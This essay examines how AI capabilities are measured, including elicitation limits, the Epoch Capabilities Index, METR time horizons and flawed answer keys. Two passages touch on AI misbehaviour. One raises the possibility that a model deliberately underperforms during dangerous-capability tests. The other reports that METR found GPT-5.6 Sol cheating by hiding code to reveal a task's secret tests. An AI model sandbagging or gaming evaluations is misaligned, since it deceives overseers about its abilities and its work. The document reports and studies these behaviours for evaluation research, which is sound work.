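Evaluators of dangerous abilities have a different reason to look at the best case. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test can only show a lower bound on a model's abilities. A model that breaks into a computer system during a test can do at least that much, but one that fails might still succeed with a better prompt, better tools or further training.

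One example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of computer security tasks, it exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. When Google's Project Naptime gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The tools added 66 percentage points and the extra attempts another 29, so taking the best of several attempts would have been a poor substitute for better tools. An average score was just as misleading under the original conditions, but under the new ones it would have captured most of the model's ability.

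The score rose from 5% to 100% without any change in the model, which also complicates the use of best-case scores to track progress. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 METR finding that better elicitation made a much larger difference on some agent tasks than a newer version of the model. If testers improve their tools between one model and the next, a chart of best results shows their progress as well as the models'. *Frontier Lag* concludes that a claim about ability that leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about a test set-up. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) asks developers to publish their results as lower bounds, with the test conditions, so that others know what the developers did and did not try.

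Some would dispute that a single success shows an ability. Carro and colleagues cite a philosophical definition under which a system has an ability only if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". By that standard, the App Store run shows that success is possible but doesn't yet show an ability. Barnett and Thiergart use a weaker standard, which suits their purpose because an attacker may need to succeed only once. They caution that success on a test doesn't guarantee similar success outside it, since real tasks don't come from a standard set. Real conditions can also make a system more capable than the test suggested.

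A more practical objection is that no test could ever clear a model if failure never counts as evidence. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, accept that current practice rarely gives rigorous evidence that a model cannot do something, and they treat the question as a statistical test. The evaluators choose a success probability, *p*, that would worry them, run the task many times and check whether the results rule it out. Since the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, ruling out a probability of 10% or more with 95% confidence takes 29 failures in 29 attempts. For 1% it takes 299 failures, and for 0.1% it takes 2,995. Best-case measures can therefore need large samples too, because showing that a model almost never succeeds takes hundreds or thousands of attempts, even though one may be enough to show that it can.

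Those numbers apply to one set-up. GPT-4 Turbo could have failed 299 times at a bug with its original tools and still succeeded with the new ones. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can, at least in principle, overcome this problem when testing for misuse by people, if they are better than any attacker at drawing out a model's abilities. They might, for example, use a version that has had no safety training, or train it further on the dangerous task. The advantage disappears if the developer releases the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or somebody steals them. It also doesn't help much against a system that acts on its own, because it might underperform on purpose during the test or use abilities the evaluators never found.

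The same limit applies when an open-world evaluation ends in failure. Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with $3,000 in model fees and six days for each, and asked the papers' original authors to review the results. The agents handled nearly all of the engineering alone. In a survey beforehand, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the reviewers scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way on one of the questions.

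Kirgis and colleagues see this as early evidence that today's best models cannot answer open-ended research questions that take weeks. The agents failed even though the team extended the deadline by a day and asked for a clearer rewrite, so human help can't explain the result. Still, the evidence comes from five runs, two of them pilots, on two questions, and the graders knew an AI had written the papers. Both main agents also stopped with more than half their model budget unspent, so the same model might have written better papers in a set-up that made it use the rest.

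## The case for measuring task difficulty instead

An average changes when testers add easy tasks, and a best-case score can depend on a single success. To address both problems, some researchers estimate how hard each task is and then how a system's probability of success falls as tasks get harder. On this view, the average and the maximum both summarize the same curve, and progress means that the curve shifts towards harder tasks.

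The usual curve is the sigmoid, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. If a system has capability *C* and a task has difficulty *D*, the success probability is σ(*C* − *D*). This is 0.50 when *C* equals *D*, 0.73 when *C* is one unit higher and 0.27 when *C* is one unit lower. Each extra unit of capability multiplies the odds of success on every task by e, or about 2.7. The table shows how one system does on five tasks, with difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, as its capability rises by one unit twice.

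| Capability | Chance on the easiest task | Chance on the hardest task | Average score | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The curve moved the same distance both times, but the average rose by 17 points and then 14, while pass@10 rose by 6 points and then 1. Adding five more easy tasks would raise the averages without changing the capabilities in the first column.

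### The Epoch Capabilities Index

In practice nobody knows the capabilities or the difficulties in advance, so researchers have to estimate both from the scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do this for whole benchmarks. Epoch AI uses their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new results arrive. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

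score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. The slope is high when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard. A model whose capability is one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 73% if the slope is 1 and 95% if the slope is 3.

Models tested on different benchmarks can share one scale if the benchmarks have some models in common. Suppose model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. A is then one unit above the easy benchmark and one unit below the hard one, so the benchmarks are two units apart. Model B was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 50%, which puts it one unit above A. The formula predicts that B would score 88% on the easy benchmark.

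Real scores don't fit this neatly, so Ho and colleagues looked for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that made the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a mild penalty on extreme values. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible pairs. They left out any model with results on fewer than four benchmarks because its place on the scale would have been too uncertain.

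The scores alone cannot fix the zero point or the size of a unit. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves every prediction unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the capability of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 1.81 and that of OpenAI's GPT-5 was 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI rescaled the numbers by setting these two models to 130 and 150. Only differences are meaningful on this scale, as with temperatures in Celsius, so these values do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

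The frontier record on the ECI is the highest capability estimate so far. In Epoch AI's table of December 2025, the record rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024 and 154.0 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. The top models' scores are often too close to rank with confidence. Gemini 3 Pro's confidence interval was 151.5 to 158.4, while that of GPT-5.2, two points behind, was 149.0 to 157.0.

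Epoch AI estimates that the record has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026), in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, reports a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. The two rates cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, so the gap between them is weak evidence that the rise has accelerated.

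### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. It first proposed this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), after finding that human time strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates with new models, describes the current procedure.

METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of their successful attempts, so successes after one hour and four hours give a time of two hours. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses expert estimates. Each AI agent then makes six runs at every task, about 1,000 runs in all. METR fits a curve to the agent's results, which in simplified form is

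*p* = σ(*α* × (ln *h* − ln *t*))

where *t* is the human time for the task and *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the success probability is 50%. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is the time at which *α* × (ln *h* − ln *t*) equals ln 4. This gives *t* = *h* × 4^(−1/*α*). With a slope of 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with a slope of 2 it is half.

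The same runs of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026, gave a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours. A curve through 16 hours and 3 hours would put the 99% horizon at about four minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

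The threshold also affects how large an improvement looks. The 50% horizon rose 145%, from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. At the 80% threshold, the increase was only about 40%, according to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026). Opus 4.6's success rate fell more gradually as tasks got longer, so most of its gain was on long tasks that it completed only some of the time.

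A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do, so it doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts would help it only with the tasks where its results were mixed.

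METR updated its measurements again in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He also reports that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase each year.

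METR's results also depend on what it counts as a success. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on its ReAct agent software. The examples in METR's (2026) *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* include hiding code in intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. METR warned that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. Suppose an agent attempts a task six times, succeeding honestly twice, succeeding by cheating twice and failing twice. Its success rate is 33% if the cheating runs count as failures, 50% if they are left out and 67% if they count as successes. Over many tasks, such choices can shift the whole curve.

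### Few tasks at the hard end

Both scales are least certain for the newest models. Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and it had to guess how long people take on them more often than it did for shorter tasks. Since May 2026 it has warned that measurements above 16 hours with that set of tasks are unreliable.

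Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. That should reduce the uncertainty caused by having too few long tasks. It does less to settle how long the tasks take people, because paying enough professionals to spend a week or more on each one is expensive. Earlier estimates have held up fairly well when the tasks changed. When METR enlarged its collection in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 models, the new values generally lay within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026, announcement of Time Horizon 1.1).

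Human time also depends on whom METR hires. Lewis notes that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as hired professionals on tasks taken from METR's code. This difference matters a lot for anyone who reads a two-hour horizon as two hours of an expert employee's work. METR itself compares its tasks to the work of a new hire or freelancer. The difference has much less effect on the trend, because halving all the human times would halve every horizon and leave the doubling time the same.

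The fitted curve can also give odd results. Lewis reports that changing Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks into successes lowers its 50% horizon by about a quarter. Without those failures, the best-fitting curve is steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length, although the 80% horizon rises. Being more reliable on easy tasks should not make a model look less capable, so this result suggests that a single sigmoid doesn't fit short and long tasks equally well.

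The ECI has a similar weakness at the top of its scale. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have yet scored well on them. It is hard to tell from scores close to zero whether a benchmark is slightly too hard or far too hard.

### One ability or several

Placing every model on one line assumes that a better model is better at everything, apart from chance. Ho and colleagues accept that this is false but assume it for simplicity. In their results, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low ECI scores, and it now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

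In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested how much a single number leaves out. He used the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks of a public leaderboard from July 2026. A configuration is a model at one effort setting, so some models appear several times. Four of the benchmarks stand in for paid work, such as customer service for a bank. Zhu then applied factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden variables behind a set of correlated scores.

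When he extracted three such factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share. A curve based on release date accounted for about half of the variation in that first factor. The four work benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule he set in advance, so the single index holds up well by this test.

Zhu's second test was less favourable to a single number. He hid one work benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and the three factors explained 81%. This improvement was small but larger than chance would explain, and he found a similar one for the eight other benchmarks. However, it reversed when he used prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data worse. The data covered only 96 configurations from one leaderboard, so this is modest evidence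 that a single number misses something real.

Other researchers have found one, two or three underlying abilities in language models. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement partly to the changing set of AI systems they tested. The answer also depends on which models are being compared. Two models released three years apart differ mostly in general ability, so a single index summarizes the progress between them reasonably well. Two models from the same month may differ little in general ability, and their particular strengths may matter more.

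Real work gives a stronger reason for caution. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents complete the company's own research tasks without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success falls as tasks get longer, as the difficulty view predicts, and the curve has clearly moved. But the agents failed more than half the tasks that take people two to four hours, while METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about a working week. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves finished models to users. Human time is therefore a poor guide to difficulty across very different kinds of tasks.

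The choice of threshold matters here too. A rough sigmoid fit through the two October figures, with each band placed at its geometric middle, crosses 50% at a little over two hours, compared with a little under one hour in March. The 80% point rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16. Two points are far too few for a reliable curve, and the 80% readings lie well outside the data's range. Still, the pattern agrees with *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, in which Naam argues that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

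METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Its November update included tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. OpenAI's success rates may understate progress, because researchers may hand over harder work as the agents improve.

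### Whether the scale has real units

Lewis argues that even if all these measurements were precise, they couldn't show how much better one model is than another. To say that progress has sped up or slowed down, researchers need a scale on which one unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always stands for the same amount of warming. He thinks no measure of AI capability has this property, though scores can show which of two models is better and whether a model has reached a particular milestone.

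The ECI gets its units from the sigmoid curve it fits to benchmark data. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the formula counts a rise from 27% to 50% as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Lewis compares this with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only by convention. A different curve would give different steps, and a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% fits the data about as well as the sigmoid (an R² of 0.868 against 0.864, where 1 is a perfect fit).

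Lewis concedes that swapping one curve for another mostly changes fine details. The more serious assumption is that every benchmark's curve has the same shape and differs only in position and slope. Without that assumption, the data can only rank the models. Similarly, a pupil who scores six out of ten on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one who scores four, but the scores don't show that she is 50% better.

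The choice of unit matters most when researchers look for changes in the speed of progress. Epoch AI found that the record on the ECI rose 90% faster after April 2024, and points to a similar acceleration of 40% in METR's horizons from October of that year. Lewis suggests that the tests themselves could explain both accelerations. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mainly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Models released around then were unusually good at these skills, so the index may have given more weight to what they did best. METR's tasks also shift from short software actions to longer projects at about the point where progress seems to speed up.

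He calls this evidence far from conclusive, since better models and steeper benchmarks may just have arrived at the same time. One independent benchmark, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, which fits his account. But the timing also fits Epoch AI's preferred explanation, that AI companies began to rely much more on reinforcement learning and on models that reason before answering.

The choice of units also explains why the ECI suggests steady progress and METR's chart suggests explosive growth. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale closely tracks the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85). When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year means the horizon doubles about every four months. The same data are therefore compatible with linear growth in the ECI and exponential growth in the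 time horizon.

Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 added 426 minutes to it. If hours of human work were the true unit of capability, that one step would exceed all earlier progress in AI, which Lewis considers absurd. He suggests that time horizons may grow exponentially because people need many times longer for a problem that is only somewhat harder for them. A child may take weeks to answer a question that a mathematician answers in minutes, without being thousands of times less able.

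Defenders of time horizons can reply that an hour is a real unit. Employers pay by the hour, so a system that can do tasks twice as long may be worth more in a way that ECI points don't measure. Lewis takes this argument seriously but thinks time horizons are only loosely linked to actual work. While horizons grew from about one hour to five, METR's studies of software developers went from finding a 20% slowdown to finding a 20% speed-up, and both figures carry many caveats.

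Another reply is that a unit can have an exact meaning. If all tasks had the same slope, one more unit of capability would multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every task. Chess ratings work this way, so a 100-point lead always means about a 64% chance of winning, whether the players are beginners or masters. The ECI doesn't work this way because its benchmarks have different slopes, but researchers could try to build a set with equal slopes. Lewis answers that this would be a sound scale of how well models answer test questions, but that it would show the size of a gain in mathematics only if test performance rose in proportion to mathematical ability.

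Epoch AI makes the bolder claim that a ten-point rise should "in theory" be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Early results do not support this well. The method measured the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as possibly twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had been more impressed by the earlier one. Ho and colleagues suggest that several strong models between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the second jump feel smaller, and that the data for older models are sparse.

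Lewis accepts that people can often tell with confidence which of two gaps is larger when the gaps differ greatly, even for something as vague as democracy. The gap between the United States and North Korea is obviously wider than the gap between Iceland and the United States. Similarly, GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra clearly differ more than two models released a month apart. Such comparisons depend on the scale only when the gaps are similar in size.

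In November 2026 METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic, measured on Epoch AI's ECI, had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The doubling would still hold if Epoch AI moved the scale's zero point or changed the size of every unit equally, but it might not hold if points on different parts of the scale represent different amounts of improvement. If a point near the top stood for half as much improvement as a point lower down, the same data would show no acceleration. If it stood for more improvement than a lower point, the acceleration would be greater than METR found. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't cover this possibility, because it is calculated with the scale held fixed.

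## What a bounded scale does to averages and maxima

The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon have no upper limit, but most published benchmark scores run from 0 to 100%. On a bounded scale, the best of several results starts to rise before the average does and also nears the upper limit sooner.

### The best of ten attempts

Suppose testers grade each attempt at a task between 0 and 1, for instance by the share of requirements it meets, and the chance of a score of *x* or less is *x*ᵃ. With *a* = 1 every score is equally likely, and a larger *a* shifts scores towards 1. The average score is 1 minus the area under this curve between 0 and 1, which is 1 − 1/(*a* + 1), or *a*/(*a* + 1).

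The best of *n* independent attempts is *x* or less only if all *n* attempts are, which has probability (*x*ᵃ)ⁿ = *x*ⁿᵃ. This is the same curve with *na* in place of *a*, so the best of *n* averages *na*/(*na* + 1). When *a* is 1, a single attempt averages 0.50 and the best of ten averages 10/11, or 0.91. When *a* is 9, a single attempt averages 0.90 and the best of ten averages 90/91, or 0.99.

Modeling a system near the floor requires a curve that bunches the scores near 0, such as the cumulative distribution 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵇ, which has an average of 1/(*b* + 1). One attempt falls short of a perfect score by *b*/(*b* + 1) on average. Integration by parts shows that adding attempt number *k* multiplies the expected shortfall of the best score by *kb*/(*kb* + 1). With *b* = 9, the shortfall after ten attempts is 9/10 × 18/19 × … × 90/91, or 0.73, so the best of ten averages 0.27. At *b* = 1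 every score is again equally likely, so the two curves coincide at an average of 0.5.

| Average | Best of ten | Rise in the average since the row above | Rise in the best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | | |
| 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

Someone who follows only the best of ten would see rapid progress while the average is still between 1% and 10%, but almost none while the average climbs from 50% to 90%, when the system becomes dependable enough for many uses. The exact figures depend on the curves. If the first curve also describes the low scores, the best of ten rises even earlier, from 9% to 53% as the average goes from 1% to 10%.

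### Three benchmarks with the same average

When each attempt either passes or fails, how far pass@10 rises above the average depends on how success probabilities vary from task to task. A system can average 0.50 on three benchmarks and have a very different pass@10 on each.

| Success probabilities | Average | pass@10 | Gain from extra attempts | Still unsolved after ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every task | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.499 | 0.001 |
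| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Mostly near 0 or 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

On the first benchmark, the chance of ten failures is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. On the second, it is the average of (1 − *p*)¹⁰ over *p* from 0 to 1, which is 1/11, or about 0.09. On the third, the success probabilities follow a Beta(0.2, 0.2) distribution, which puts about a third of the tasks below 0.1 and another third above 0.9. The average chance of ten failures there is the product of (0.2 + *k*)/(0.4 + *k*) for *k* from 0 to 9, which is about 0.31.

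All three systems miss half of the points, but for different reasons. The first can already solve every task, but unreliably. Its average could double without it learning to solve anything new, and its pass@10 would barely change. There are many tasks that the third almost never solves. Better reliability on the tasks it solves within ten attempts could raise its average to at most 0.69, and its pass@100 would be only 0.81. Both measures can therefore still rise for this system, but much of the increase would require new abilities.

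GPT-5's results on FrontierMath look more like the third case. It solved 29% of the problems in one run, and Epoch AI found that it solved 43% at least once in eight runs. With a 29% chance on every problem, it would have solved about 94% at least once in eight runs.

### Log-odds and error rates

A common fix is to convert scores to log-odds, which stretches the ends of the scale. If a system's success rate is *p*, its odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of those odds. When the odds double every year, the score rises by less and less as it nears the ceiling, but the log-odds rise by about 0.69 every year.

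Log-odds also remove the disagreement in the upper half of the first calculation. An average of *a*/(*a* + 1) has odds of *a*, and a best of ten of 10*a*/(10*a* + 1) has odds of 10*a*. The odds of the best of ten are therefore ten times those of the average, so the log-odds of the two rise in parallel. Near the floor, they rise almost in parallel. As the average goes from 0.01 to 0.10, its log-odds rise by 2.4, while those of the best of ten rise by 2.5.

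Researchers can also count errors instead of successes. A rise from 90% to 99% looks small, but it removes nine errors in ten. The inverse of the error rate, 1/(1 − *p*), goes from 10 to 100 and shows how many tasks a system attempts per failure. Applied to the same improvement from the first calculation, the three scales give three different answers about which measure rose faster:

| Scale | Average | Best of ten | Which rose more |
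|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.91 to 0.99 | The average |
| Odds | 1 to 9 | 10 to 90 | Neither (both ninefold) |
| Inverse error rate | 2 to 10 | 11 to 91 | The best of ten (about eightfold, against fivefold) |

So no scale settles the question by itself. The inverse error rate makes sense when each failure has a cost, because a company that halves its failures roughly halves that cost. It measures progress poorly when scores are near zero, because a system that goes from solving 1% of tasks to 10% reduces its error rate only from 99% to 90%.

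Stretching the ends of the scale also magnifies noise there. On a benchmark of 290 problems, going from 145 correct answers to 146 raises the log-odds by 0.014, but going from 288 to 289 raises them by 0.70, and a perfect score has infinite log-odds. One lucky guess or grading mistake near the ceiling therefore changes the log-odds about fifty times as much as one in the middle.

The log-odds of a single benchmark have had mixed success as a measure of capability. Ho and colleagues used them to predict METR's time horizons. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, gave an R² of 0.75, compared with 0.85 for their combined index. FrontierMath gave 0.97, but with only about ten models. The median over the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62.

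No formula can recover a difference between models that the test did not measure. For example, Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first GPT model and its much more capable successor, GPT-2, would both score 0% on FrontierMath.

### What a lead in compute is worth

The choice between a bounded score and its stretched version can reverse a policy conclusion. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a leading developer that spends more on training every year with a developer on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. In the paper's worked example, these improvements multiply the fixed-budget developer's effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) by about 3.8 each year. The leader also triples its spending every year, so its effective compute grows about elevenfold annually.

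If a score has an upper limit and never falls as compute grows, the gap between the two developers must eventually shrink to zero. Both developers' effective compute keeps growing, so their scores climb towards the same limit, and the leader approaches it sooner. If a measure has no limit, the gap can keep growing. For example, if the measure rises by one point for every tenfold increase in compute, the leader's advantage grows by about half a point a year forever. Under mild conditions, the gap in an unbounded measure disappears only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

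Fogelson and colleagues show that many bounded measures have a close relative without an upper limit:

| Bounded measure | Unbounded counterpart | How they correspond |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Number of nines, the logarithm of 1/error | 90%, 99% and 99.9% are one, two and three nines |
| Win rate against a fixed opponent | Bradley–Terry strength, where a player's share of the combined strength is its chance of winning | Being 9, 99 or 999 times as strong as the opponent wins 90%, 99% or 99.9% of games |
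| Success rate on a fixed task | Time horizon | An error rate of 1% per step gives an even chance of finishing 69 steps, and 0.1% gives 693 |

The last row comes from a simple model in which a task consists of independent steps and any mistake makes the whole task fail. The chance of finishing *n* steps is (1 − error)ⁿ, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the achievable task about ten times as long. On a one-step task, the same improvement raises the success rate by less than one percentage point.

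To illustrate this, Fogelson and colleagues draw both kinds of measure from one trend, based on METR's early time horizons. Their constants give these values:

| March of | Leader's success on a one-hour task | Fixed-budget developer's success | Leader's 50% horizon | Fixed-budget developer's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12% | 12% | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 2025 | 51% | 29% | 64 minutes | 22 minutes |
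| 2028 | 96% | 69% | 37 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 2033 | over 99.9% | 97% | 14,000 hours | 67 hours |

On the one-hour task, the gap grows to about 34 points in late 2026 and then shrinks to less than 3 points by 2033, while the gap in horizons keeps growing. These are stylised estimates, not forecasts. They assume that horizons double every seven months, but recent estimates are closer to four months. A faster trend would change the dates but not the pattern.

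Export controls on chips only delay a rival if capability is measured by the one-hour task, but they protect a lasting advantage if it is measured by the time horizon. Both conclusions are right for their own measure, and which one matters depends on the type of harm. If a model becomes dangerous once it can reliably do one thing, such as reproduce a known software vulnerability, the bounded measure is more relevant, and developers on small budgets will eventually reach the threshold. If the harm depends on how many targets a model can attack or how fast it works, there may be no such threshold.

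A phone can now beat the world chess champion, so extra computing power no longer helps anyone who only wants to beat people, though it may still help someone who wants to beat other engines.

Fogelson and colleagues concede that convergence may take a long time, and the gap on a bounded measure widens before it narrows. The fixed-budget developer also catches up only if improvements in chips and algorithms reach it, and companies can keep their best methods secret. Even a tiny lead can matter where the top-scoring model wins the whole contract. Measures without a theoretical limit can also stop rising, as chess-style ratings did in some board games when programs got more computing power per move.

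Pass@k, a best-of-many score on pass-or-fail tasks, is bounded too. As long as every task has some chance of success, it approaches 100% as *k* grows, so a developer cannot stay ahead of its rivals indefinitely by paying for more attempts.

### Tasks near the frontier

The most direct fix is to add harder tasks. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, explain why a benchmark has to keep adding them. In their model, a task best separates the top systems when its difficulty is close to their ability. Tasks so easy that every system solves them, or so hard that none does, don't help tell the systems apart. A task is also less informative if it has leaked into training data.

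On a sigmoid curve, two systems with capabilities of 4 and 5 succeed 98.2% and 99.3% of the time on a task of difficulty 0, a gap of about one point. At difficulty 4.5 they succeed 38% and 62% of the time, a gap of 24 points. At difficulty 9 both succeed less than 2% of the time, and the gap is again about one point. Even allowing for the smaller random variation near the floor and ceiling, testers would need about 24 times as many tasks of difficulty 0 or 9 as tasks of difficulty 4.5 to tell the systems apart equally well.

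A bounded scale changes what an average measures as a benchmark ages. Suppose the top systems always solve 80 of its 100 tasks. A system that improves by 25 percentage points on the other 20 gains only 5 points overall. The average still ranks these systems correctly, but differences between them now come only from the 20 hard tasks and appear a fifth as large.

Esposito and Zhang argue that replacing solved tasks gets more expensive because few experts can write questions at the limit of what AI systems can do. They report pay data from micro1, a company that hires professionals for AI training and evaluation. People doing the hardest quarter of the tasks earned a premium over their main-job pay that was 28 percentage points higher than the premium for those doing the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. This supports the claim that hard evaluation work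 costs more, but it is weaker evidence for their model's assumption that the cost accelerates as systems improve. Esposito and Zhang did not test the model on benchmark results.

### Wrong answer keys

Mistakes in the answer key are also hardest to notice on the hardest tasks. If a share *e* of the tasks has a key that no correct answer can match, a perfect system scores 1 − *e*. The true ceiling is then below 100%, and an unsolved task may be faulty rather than hard.

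For example, Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of the problems in FrontierMath contained errors, and in October 2025 it allowed for 10% when it calculated how many problems were out of reach. According to a May 2026 notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the final share as 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. If each of those errors had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect system would have scored 58% on the old set.

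Epoch AI found errors in 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the main part of the benchmark, which leaves 57% without known errors. Models had collectively solved the same share at least once by October 2025. The match may be a coincidence, because models can sometimes solve faulty problems. But many of the problems that seemed too hard for the models of 2025 may have had incorrect reference answers.

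The log-odds correction also fails when the true ceiling is unknown. Measured against 100%, a rise from 50% to 55% increases the odds from 1 to about 1.2. If the true ceiling is 58%, the same rise takes the system from 86% to 95% of the attainable score and increases its odds from about 6 to 18.

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post from an AI consultancy, compares one model's scores before and after the correction. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the old version of Tier 4, the hardest part, and 72.5% on the new one. Excluding the published examples, that is 17 of 48 problems and then 29 or 30 of 41. Epoch AI corrected only 12 problems in that tier, so the correction could explain the whole rise only if GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of them. Some of the gain probably came from differences between runs or set-ups, and the post warns that its figures come from different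 sources with wide margins of error.

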